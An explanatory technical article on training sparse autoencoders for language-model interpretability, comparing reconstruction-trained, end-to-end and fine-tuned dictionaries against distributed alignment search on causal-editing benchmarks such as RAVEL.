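# Training sparse dictionaries for causal faithfulness, and how they compare with supervised subspace search

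## How sparse dictionaries and supervised subspaces are built and compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to look for the units in which a model represents things such as the language of a text or the country a city is in. SAEs are usually trained to reproduce the internal state as exactly as possible using only a few directions. This training doesn't account for how the model uses the state, so a dictionary can reproduce the state well but split it into directions that have little to do with the model's later computation.

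Several groups have therefore proposed training dictionaries to keep the model's output the same, imitate what a layer computes, or describe the state in fewer bits. Other proposals are to choose the training text carefully or to add labels and interventions. The standard these methods have to meet is distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method in which the researcher names a concept in advance and gradient descent finds the part of the internal state that controls it.

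### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has a vector of numbers for each token, and these numbers are the model's activations. The attention and feed-forward blocks in a layer read the vector and add their results to it, producing a running sum called the residual stream. The residual stream is a convenient place to look because everything the blocks contribute has to pass through it (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *RAVEL*). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this work uses, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

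A single one of those numbers, which this literature loosely calls a neuron, seldom stands for one thing. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: a model represents more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature a direction, and gets away with it because only a few features are present at any one time. If so, an activation vector $x$ is roughly a sum of a few feature directions, and one can try to learn the directions from data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in the simplest case is

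$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation value of one latent, the basic unit of the dictionary. The right-hand equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder direction (a column of $W_{dec}$) by that activation value and adds the results. Dictionaries are large. For example, Korznikov and colleagues use 73,728 latents for the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

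Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The squared error measures how accurate the reconstruction is. The L1 term, the sum of the latents' activation values, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activation values small and the directions long. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activation values on each token. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the top-k limit across a batch of tokens. These variants change how sparsity is produced, but their goal is still reconstruction. A local SAE is one whose only goal is to reconstruct the activations at its own layer.

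Two numbers describe how well a dictionary does on its own terms. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The cross-entropy gap is the rise in the model's next-token loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the rest of the model runs as usual. For scale, one local SAE that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained at layer 6 of GPT-2 small had an L0 of 69.4 and a gap of 0.145, where the untouched model's loss is 3.139. Some benchmarks rescale the gap. The loss-recovered score that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, report is

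$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{orig}-H_0},$$

where $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, $H_{orig}$ the model's normal loss and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

### Where squared error goes wrong

Squared error sums the error over every direction of activation space, so directions along which activations vary more count for more. It does not measure how much later layers use each direction. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along a direction that barely affects the output and a variance of 1 along another that determines the next word. Reducing the error on the first direction from 3% to 1% of its variance lowers the squared error by 2, while reconstructing the second perfectly lowers it by at most 1.

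Braun and colleagues concede that this would do no harm if the model used a small, finite set of features, because a big enough SAE would find them all, whatever the weighting. But larger dictionaries keep splitting latents into narrower ones ("by" after a verb of killing, "by" before an author's name), with no obvious limit. In the extreme, each data point could have its own latent. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point with an infinitely wide SAE whose L0 is 1, which could reconstruct perfectly but would be uninformative. As long as there is more variance to explain, training allocates latents according to how much of it they explain.

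Braun and colleagues found a clear example, just before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, of a local SAE reconstructing variation that has little effect on the model's output. They took the single direction along which the activations vary most and, at every token position except the first, replaced the activation's component along it with the component from an unrelated text. This changed the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.01. (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match.) Doing the same to any other of the 30 directions with the most variance changed the output more. The local SAE still reconstructed this component accurately. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction, in a region where an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations had two. That second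 SAE reconstructed the component accurately at the first token, where its values are very large (a correlation of 0.996 between input and reconstruction), but poorly at other positions (0.262). This example covers only one direction at one layer of a small model.

It is not a quirk of GPT-2, either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that in the middle layers one direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Write $w_1$ for that share. The unexplained fraction of the total variance is then a weighted average:

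$$U_{total} = w_1\,U_{top} + (1-w_1)\,U_{rest}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the top direction almost exactly, so $U_{top}$ is close to zero and the overall unexplained variance understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. This factor is roughly 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the top direction unexplained.

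The dominant direction comes from a few outsized activations that models rely on to steer attention, and earlier work found that removing the weights behind them can wreck a model. Delisle and Tan show that a squared-error score can depend almost entirely on this one direction. They also show that this makes SAEs worse, since training SAEs with the direction removed and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the model by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

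### Causal variables and interchange interventions

Testing whether a network uses a feature requires a prediction about what should happen when the feature changes. The prediction comes from a causal model, a small program with named variables that describes how the network might be solving a task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives one for two-digit addition. One of its variables is the carry, which is 1 when the units digits add up to 10 or more. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the carry is set to 0 and nothing else is changed, the program returns 32.

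An interchange intervention tries the same thing on the network. The researcher runs the network on a source input (30 + 47, which has no carry) and records the values of chosen features, then runs it on the base input, 17 + 25, with those features overwritten by the recorded values. An answer of 32 is evidence that the features play the role of the carry. The values always come from a real input, which makes the test fairer than injecting noise or zeros. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of many input pairs on which the network and the causal model agree. The criterion has been stable for years, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still defines a causal model as a faithful abstraction of a language model when matching interventions on the two predict the same counterfactual output.

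Everything then depends on which features one swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a toy network why neurons can be the wrong choice. The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q,$$

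and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and try to change only p. The answer should flip to "true". Copying the first neuron across gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which falls short of 1.8, so the answer stays "false" and the hypothesis looks refuted. Rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees first, however, and its coordinates are simply p and q. Copy the first coordinate, rotate forward again, and the sum is 1.88. The variable was there all along, at an angle to the neurons.

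### Distributed alignment search

DAS learns that angle. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a causal variable, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, work out from the causal model what the output should be if the variable takes its source value and everything else stays as in the base. This is the counterfactual label.
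3. Run the language model on both inputs and record the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$. Rotate both with the same orthogonal matrix, which starts out random.
4. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector. Rotate back, and let the model finish its run from there.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the model's output and the counterfactual label, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay frozen.

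If the $k$ columns of $U$ are the learned directions, the third and fourth steps amount to

$$h' = h_b + UU^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The intervention changes the base vector only within the subspace, by adding the part of the difference between the two vectors that lies there. Huang and colleagues learn only the subspace's $k$ directions, which takes less computation than learning a full rotation. Researchers normally choose the size $k$ by hand, but Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, also learns the boundary of the subspace.

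The DAS loss has no reconstruction or sparsity term. It is the evaluation test itself, applied to training pairs, so DAS predictably does well on held-out pairs of the same kind. But each subspace serves only one variable, which someone has to think of beforehand. An SAE trains once on ordinary text and might find variables nobody had thought of, so it could still be worth having even if it does worse than DAS on this test, though the shortfall matters.

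DAS can also find structure that a network never learned to use. Geiger and colleagues ran it on randomly initialised networks that perform at chance. Interchange accuracy did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. So a high DAS score in a wide model is strong evidence that a subspace can control the answer, but somewhat weaker evidence that the model normally uses that subspace to produce it.

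### Choosing features with a mask

An SAE supplies thousands of latents without saying which of them have to do with countries. Binary masking fills the gap. Let $f_b$ and $f_s$ be the latents' activation values on the base and the source. The mask has one trainable number per latent, collected in a vector $m$, and the swapped values are

$$f = \bigl(1-\sigma(m/T)\bigr)\odot f_b + \sigma(m/T)\odot f_s ,$$

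where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder turns $f$ back into an activation vector, the model finishes its run, and training adjusts $m$ to lower the cross-entropy on the counterfactual label. Meanwhile the temperature $T$ falls, so that each latent ends up either keeping its base value or taking its source value. Karvonen and colleagues lower $T$ from 1 to 0.0001 over two passes through 7,000 examples.

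Both sides of the comparison therefore use supervision. The mask trains on the same sort of counterfactual data as DAS, and the same procedure also works on plain neurons or on principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in order). Mueller and colleagues stress that DAS is the only method in their comparison that uses supervision to build its features; the others use it only to select among existing ones. A gap between SAEs and DAS thus reflects a difference in how they build features. The SAE also gives the mask more features to choose from than neurons do. On Gemma-2-2B, a mask over the dictionary described earlier has 73,728 entries, compared with 2,304 for a mask over neurons.

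Huang and colleagues originally instead selected latents with a linear classifier trained to predict the attribute. This method finds latents that carry information about a country whether or not they affect the model's answer, so the paper's SAE scores can't be compared directly with later scores obtained using masks.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on the causal-editing test, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. A supervised mask over a very large set of directions can evidently achieve a good score even when the directions are close to arbitrary. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's training found the model's own features, and comparisons between SAEs deserve more weight than absolute scores.

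Only SAEs are handicapped by reconstruction error. A rotation is exactly reversible, but encoding and decoding with an SAE loses part of the activation, which can change the model's answer before any swap. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding the lost part back after the swap, found that this often lowered the final score by about 0.02, and left it out.

### RAVEL and the disentangle score

The causal-editing test is RAVEL, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of facts about entities. It covers 3,552 cities as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent. The aim is to change one attribute without changing the others. Researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, because an intervention on a fact the model gets wrong is hard to interpret.

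In one example, Paris is the base, Tokyo is the source and country is the target. The model reads "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher records the supposed country features at the Tokyo token. The model then reads "Paris is in the country of" with those values inserted at the Paris token, and it should answer "Japan". With the same values inserted, it should still complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". No real city is in both Japan and Europe, so the model can give both answers only if the features encode country separately from continent.

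Cause is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute takes the source's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share in which the other attributes keep the base's value. The disentangle score is the average of the two.

| What the swap changes | Country answer | Continent answer | Cause | Iso | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | Japan | Europe | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Everything | Japan | Asia | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
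| Nothing | France | Europe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Continent only | France | Asia | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

A method that overwrites the whole vector and a method that does nothing both score 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is only slightly better than either. In practice, an intervention can score below 0.5. When Huang and colleagues swapped the entire vector in Llama2-7B, they got about 0.40, which implies that the model gave neither city's answer on a fair number of prompts.

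A perfect 1.0 may be unattainable too. Some attributes, such as country and language, are so closely linked that none of the supervised methods Huang and colleagues tried could separate them. Training also has to optimise both halves of the score. A DAS subspace trained for Cause alone tends to change other attributes along with the target, so Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version whose loss also penalises changes to the untargeted attributes. Karvonen and colleagues use a multi-task DAS, trained jointly with a mask, as their upper reference point, and it reaches 0.87.

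### The fraction of the gap closed

Raw scores from different models, layers and sets of attributes do not line up. What does carry over is a method's position between two reference points, and Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, supply the natural pair. Masked neurons are the baseline, since a dictionary that cannot beat the model's own coordinates has added nothing for this purpose. DAS is what they call the skyline. From these one can define

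$$\text{fraction of the gap closed} = \frac{S_{method}-S_{neurons}}{S_{DAS}-S_{neurons}},$$

where $S$ is the score on the same test. Neurons get 0 and DAS gets 1. At layer 1 of GPT-2 small, with country as the target, Chaudhary and Geiger's neurons score 0.71 and their DAS 0.94. A dictionary at 0.80 would have closed 39% of the gap. An intervention that changes nothing, at 0.5, comes out at about −91%.

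The measure works with both interchange accuracy and the disentangle score. It also works with errors, where lower is better, because the signs cancel. It fails when the two reference points nearly coincide or swap places. In one of Mueller and colleagues' question-answering tasks, for example, masked neurons at their best layer reach 99% on Gemma-2-2B and DAS reaches 94%, so there is no gap to close. A method could also in principle score above 1, because the DAS subspace is only the best that gradient descent found. Evidence about circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, requires separate metrics.

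Changing an SAE's training objective might raise this fraction above what a local SAE achieves. A clean test would vary only the objective and hold the model, layer, dictionary size, L0 and mask training fixed. Karvonen and colleagues come close to this design by training their SAEs on the same data in the same order, but all seven types they compare are trained for reconstruction.

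## Dictionaries trained to preserve the model's output

A local SAE devotes latents to directions that later layers barely use. Braun and colleagues (2024) addressed this with end-to-end training, which runs those later layers during training and scores the dictionary on the resulting prediction. Most later work on the idea either modifies their losses or looks for a way to get the same effect with less compute.

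### Three losses

The baseline is the local loss, squared error plus the L1 penalty. For the end-to-end loss, Braun and colleagues replace the activation $x^{(l)}$ at the SAE's layer $l$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}^{(l)}$, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token distribution $\hat{y}$ with the original distribution $y$:

$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

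The loss has no term that compares the reconstruction with the activation. The gradient passes back through all the later layers, but only the SAE's weights change. Tamkin and colleagues had earlier trained a similar dictionary end to end, but they needed to train the language model along with it, which alters the model one wants to interpret.

The last version adds the squared error at every later layer:

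$$L_{e2e+ds} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},y) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{x}^{(k)}-x^{(k)}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ when the model runs on the reconstruction, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. The loss still has no error term at layer $l$ itself, so the SAE can drop any part of the activation that doesn't affect later layers. Below, "KL-only SAEs" are those trained with $L_{e2e}$, and "downstream SAEs" are those trained with $L_{e2e+ds}$.

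Both losses use the KL divergence from the model's own prediction, although the usual yardstick, the cross-entropy gap, depends on the next token in real text. The two can disagree. Suppose the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 and a wrong word 0.4, and a reconstruction shifts this to 0.8 and 0.2. The next-token loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, so a dictionary trained on that loss would get credit for the change. The KL divergence rises from zero to about 0.1, because the model's actual prediction was 0.6. An SAE is supposed to describe the model as it is, mistakes included, which makes KL the better target. (If the text were a sample from the model itself, the expected cross-entropy gap would equal the KL divergence of the altered distribution from the original. On real text the gap can even be negative.)

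### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues gave each SAE 46,080 latents, 60 for every dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream, and trained it on 400,000 text samples of 1,024 tokens. They picked three layer 6 SAEs with similar cross-entropy gaps to compare closely. A live latent is one that activates at least once in 500,000 tokens.

| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Live latents | Cross-entropy gap | Training time |
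|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The KL-only SAE uses 40% as many latents per token as the local SAE and does about as little damage to the model. The downstream SAE uses a few more latents per token than the KL-only SAE, but it does less damage and has by far the smallest working dictionary. When L0 is held equal, anywhere between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end SAE have a gap less than 45% as large as the local SAE's. The same pattern appears at layers 2 and 10 and in a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. At layer 10, the local SAE uses 162.7 latents per token and has a gap of 0.122, while the KL-only SAE uses 62.3 and has a gap of 0.131.

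The improvement from end-to-end training seems to come from the objective rather than the extra compute, at least for the kind of SAE that Braun and colleagues trained. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, but enlarging the local dictionary to 76,800 latents or doubling the training data made no noticeable difference. All their SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes latents systematically undershoot their proper values and leaves plenty of room for improvement. The advantage could be smaller for top-k SAEs, which don't have this penalty.

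The smaller dictionaries were no harder to interpret. One language model explained each latent using the examples that activated it most strongly, and another tried to predict the latent's activations from the explanation. Scores for local and downstream SAEs did not differ at similar L0, but at similar cross-entropy gaps the downstream latents scored higher at layers 2 and 6. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was 0.04 higher in the local SAE than in the downstream SAE, and 0.166 higher than in the KL-only SAE, which suggests more feature splitting in the local SAE.

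### The same output by a different route

The KL-only SAE has a serious weakness. Its reconstructions nearly preserve the model's prediction, but the activations at every layer between the SAE and the output are much further from the originals than with a local SAE. The model may be producing this prediction through a computation it doesn't normally perform. For instance, a latent could affect the output through a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose.

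The KL-only SAE's output is on average only 31% as long as the original activation vector at layer 6 and 15% at layer 10 (excluding the first token), compared with 92% and 91% for the local SAE. The model can still use these shorter vectors because each block normalises the residual stream before processing it, which restores the usual scale. But each block adds its result to the unnormalised stream. If the original vector has length 100 and the next block adds a vector of length 10, the addition is a tenth as long as the original. If the stream has shrunk to 31, the same addition is nearly a third as long, so later blocks' additions are about three times as large relative to the stream as usual. Scale accounts for only part of the discrepancy, because when Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs came much closer to the original model, but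 the KL-only SAE was still the furthest from it.

The KL-only latents also depend on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Braun and colleagues trained each type of SAE with two seeds and looked for each latent's closest counterpart in the other dictionary. Local and downstream SAEs mostly learned similar latents both times, while KL-only SAEs learned quite different ones. Evidently, many sets of directions preserve the output about equally well, and at most one of them can be the set the model uses. Local SAEs are only relatively stable, however. Paulo and Belrose later found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features (cited in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*).

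The downstream term is meant to prevent these alternative routes, and it largely does. From a few layers after the SAE onwards, the downstream SAE's errors are almost the same as the local SAE's, even though it uses about half as many latents. The downstream SAE still shrinks activations at its own layer (to 56% of their length at layer 6), where no term penalises this. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that later activations also contain unimportant variation, so an SAE that has to reproduce them may again use latents for things the output doesn't depend on. They also tuned the balance between the terms only a little, and ended up with a $\beta$ of 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10.

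Braun and colleagues raise a more general objection to their own method. Researchers had long judged an SAE by the loss after inserting it into the model, and by Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They reply that interpretability researchers should want explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so one should optimise for this directly. This is a fair defence of the target, but a small cross-entropy gap is still weaker evidence for an end-to-end SAE than for a local one, as the KL-only SAE shows. The evidence has to come from things the training did not optimise. Later-layer activations provided such evidence for the KL-only SAE, but they cannot do so for the downstream SAE, which is trained on them.

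Alternative routes to the same output matter more when dictionaries replace several parts of a model at once, because each one then has to work with the errors of those before it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a weight-decomposition method trained on the output distribution, and compares it with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. It also trains the transcoders on output KL, so that a difference in training signal doesn't explain the results. It then evaluates them in three settings: each transcoder reads the original model's activations, reads activations that already contain earlier errors, or is the only replacement in the model. Transcoders that reproduced every block's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three, so a set that did well only in the setting it was trained for would have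 learned to compensate for its own errors.

### A short fine-tune at the end

End-to-end training did not become widespread, mainly because it takes much more computation than local training. Local training needs the language model only to produce activations, which researchers can compute once, shuffle, and use for many SAEs. With a KL loss, the full model has to run separately for each SAE, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that training six SAEs at a middle layer this way could take up to 48 times as much language-model computation as training them locally.

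Karvonen, who is also the lead author of SAEBench, proposes training on squared error for most of the run and adding the KL divergence only at the end. In the main experiments this meant 475 million tokens of ordinary training followed by 25 million with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigr), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

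The squared error here is measured at the SAE's own layer, whereas Braun and colleagues' downstream term applies only to later layers. Training recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch because the squared error can be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer. The gradient has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant, since otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out. With $\alpha$ held constant, a 1% reduction in either term lowers the loss by the same amount. The total also stays on the scale of the original loss, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training roughly carries over.

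The short fine-tune reduced the cross-entropy gap by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents, it matched or beat training on the combined loss from the start when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active per token, and took about half the time. With only 20 active latents, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone did as well as the full end-to-end run or slightly better, a much less favorable result for end-to-end training than Braun and colleagues reported. This comparison used top-k SAEs, so the difference is consistent with the suspicion that ReLU SAEs have more to gain from end-to-end training.

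Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL alone. The loss on held-out text was virtually the same, but the squared error was significantly worse. Many solutions would preserve the output equally well, so keeping squared error in the training loss holds the SAE close to the original activations without reducing output quality.

### Adapting the model around a fixed dictionary

Another way to reduce the gap is to leave the SAE alone and adjust the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, insert a finished SAE and train small corrections to the model's weights so that its output matches the original model's again. Each weight matrix $W$ stays frozen and gains a low-rank correction:

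$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx ,$$

where $A$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $B$ a short, wide one. The product $AB$ can change the layer's behaviour along only a few directions, which keeps the number of trained weights small. For SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE. Adapting earlier layers would change the SAE's input and therefore its L0.

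Adapting the model with 15 million tokens of training reduced the gap by 30 to 55% across Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and SAEs of various sizes, sparsities and layers. The remaining gaps were between 0.01 and 0.17. On Gemma-2-2B, a top-k SAE with an adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours of training, compared with 243 hours for an end-to-end SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss (2.67 against 2.70), and Chen and colleagues think their end-to-end SAEs might have improved further if trained for longer than about a week.

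Adaptation helps most when a model has to run with several SAEs at once, as when researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in the next. Inserting seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B raised its loss to 7.83, which made the model useless, and adaptation reduced the loss to 2.78. With three SAEs, adaptation reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45, lower than with a single SAE and no adaptation.

The gain is uneven, since 37% of tokens ended up with a higher loss than before. Activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's with the adapters than without them, so Chen and colleagues found no sign of the detour that KL-only SAEs take. The more basic drawback is that a circuit found in the adapted model belongs to that model, and Chen and colleagues have not tested whether adaptation helps find circuits that are also faithful to the original one.

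### One easily corrected error

Fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the model are quite different operations, but they reduce the gap by similar amounts. Karvonen compared them directly and found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapters on all the model's layers and much better than adapters restricted to the layers after the SAE. A still simpler correction does well too. It takes the SAE's output $\hat{x}$ and passes on

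$$\hat{x} + UV\hat{x},$$

where $UV$ is again a low-rank matrix. This alone achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Karvonen found that adding the low-rank correction to a fine-tuned SAE gave almost no further improvement, so the two methods must be removing largely the same error. If they fixed different problems, their gains should roughly add up. Suppose the gap is 0.100, fine-tuning alone lowers it by 0.040, and the correction alone lowers it by 0.024. Additive gains would bring the gap down to about 0.036, but Karvonen's result implies it would stay close to 0.060.

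That error also appears to be simple. Karvonen got more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning from a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights. Chen and colleagues got 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers by adapting only the first layer after the SAE. Neither paper identifies the error. One candidate is Delisle and Tan's dominant direction, because training without it reduced the damage to the model by a comparable amount, without any KL term. The similar size may be a coincidence. Fine-tuning SAEs trained without that direction would test this directly, by showing how much of the gain is left.

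The low-rank correction can't have changed the dictionary much. With it, the SAE's output is $(I+UV)(W_{dec}z+b_{dec})$, so the decoder directions tilt a little, but every latent is active on the same tokens and to the same degree as before. Adapters after the SAE leave even the decoder directions unchanged, yet they close up to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. A large part of that gap is therefore unrelated to which features the SAE has found, and a smaller gap does not by itself show that an SAE has found better ones. The same holds for *ScopeSAE* (2026), which fine-tunes on squared error plus a KL term for about 20 million tokens but updates only the decoder. Full fine-tuning can also change the encoder, although in most of Karvonen's SAEs it moved the decoder more. Fine-tuning raises scores on some of SAEBench's other tests and lowers them on others, as one would expect if it mainly repairs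 the output.

### Choosing latents by their gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, bring in the effect on the output at another point. Their gradient SAE keeps squared error as its training loss and changes the rule for which latents may be active. Instead of ranking latents by their values $z_i$ alone, as a top-k SAE does, it ranks them by

$$z_i\,\bigl(1+\beta\,\lvert d_i\cdot\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rvert\bigr),$$

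where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation. The product $d_i\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ estimates how fast the loss would change if the activation moved along that direction. (The $\beta$ here is unrelated to the one in the downstream loss.)

Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. The derivatives are typically 2 or 3 times $10^{-5}$, so the bracket usually comes to between 3 and 4. A latent with a value of 5 and a derivative of $10^{-5}$ scores 10. A latent with a value of 3 and a derivative of $5\times10^{-5}$ scores 18 and takes precedence, although it accounts for less of the activation. Because only the chosen latents receive training updates, the dictionary gradually comes to consist of directions that affect the loss.

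The evidence for this rule is an experiment in which Olmo and colleagues nudged activations in random directions. The length of a nudge predicted the change in loss poorly, and nudges of the same length differed in effect by as much as three orders of magnitude. The gradient predicted the change much better, especially for small nudges in later layers.

At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs raised the model's loss slightly less than top-k SAEs with the same L0. At an L0 of 32, 34% of their latents were dead, compared with 43% for top-k SAEs and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. Gradient and top-k SAEs differed most in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to unrelated activations and measured how much this raised the probability of the tokens most associated with the latent. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for top-k SAEs, mostly because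 fewer of the gradient SAEs' latents had no effect. Human raters found gradient and top-k latents about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

These SAEs were trained on about 14 million tokens, a small fraction of what Braun and colleagues used. The rule also relies on gradients, which describe only very small changes, and there is evidence that models are insensitive to small changes around a real activation and react only to larger ones. A more serious problem for interpretation is that the encoder uses the gradient of the next-token loss even after training, and that loss depends on which token actually comes next. The set of active latents therefore depends partly on a token that is not yet in the model's input, which makes it a questionable description of what the model represents at that point.

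### A sufficient sum and its separate parts

When an SAE preserves the model's output well on some kind of text, the sum of its active latents contains nearly everything the model needs for its predictions on that text. Researchers can then leave out the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct and be fairly confident that they aren't leaving out the main cause of the behaviour.

Even sufficiency holds only on average. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small with an extra term that preserves whatever a linear classifier could read from the activations. Their output KL on ordinary text was 1 to 3% lower than that of ordinary SAEs with nearly the same squared error and L0. But in all three pairs of runs, the new SAEs lowered the model's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points, relative to the ordinary ones, on a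 standard test of name tracking, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deshpande's SAEs were not trained on KL, so the result is only weak evidence about end-to-end SAEs. It does show that output KL can improve on average over ordinary text while performance on a specific task gets worse, which matters because circuit research usually studies specific tasks.

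The larger limitation is that the output depends only on the sum, and the same sum can be split up in many ways. Ghosh and colleagues give an idea of how different these splits can be. They compared local SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B using fewer tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, the model's loss with the SAE inserted was only modestly worse than with the reference, but just 2% of latents had a close match in the reference dictionary. At 50 million tokens, the loss was very close to the reference, but only 29% of latents had a match.

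A sparsity penalty can favour merging attributes that should have separate latents. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, for France, Europe and French. A dictionary could use one latent for each, with an L0 of 3 and an L1 penalty of 3. Or it could have a single Paris latent pointing along the sum, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7. Both give the same reconstruction and therefore the same KL divergence, so the merged latent has the lower training loss as long as the dictionary has room for one latent per city. Swapping that latent for Tokyo's then changes the country, the continent and the language together. End-to-end training doesn't penalise this, because it never swaps latents. Karvonen's SAEs are at least consistent with this argument, since those trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on RAVEL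 than those trained on squared error, despite similar cross-entropy losses.

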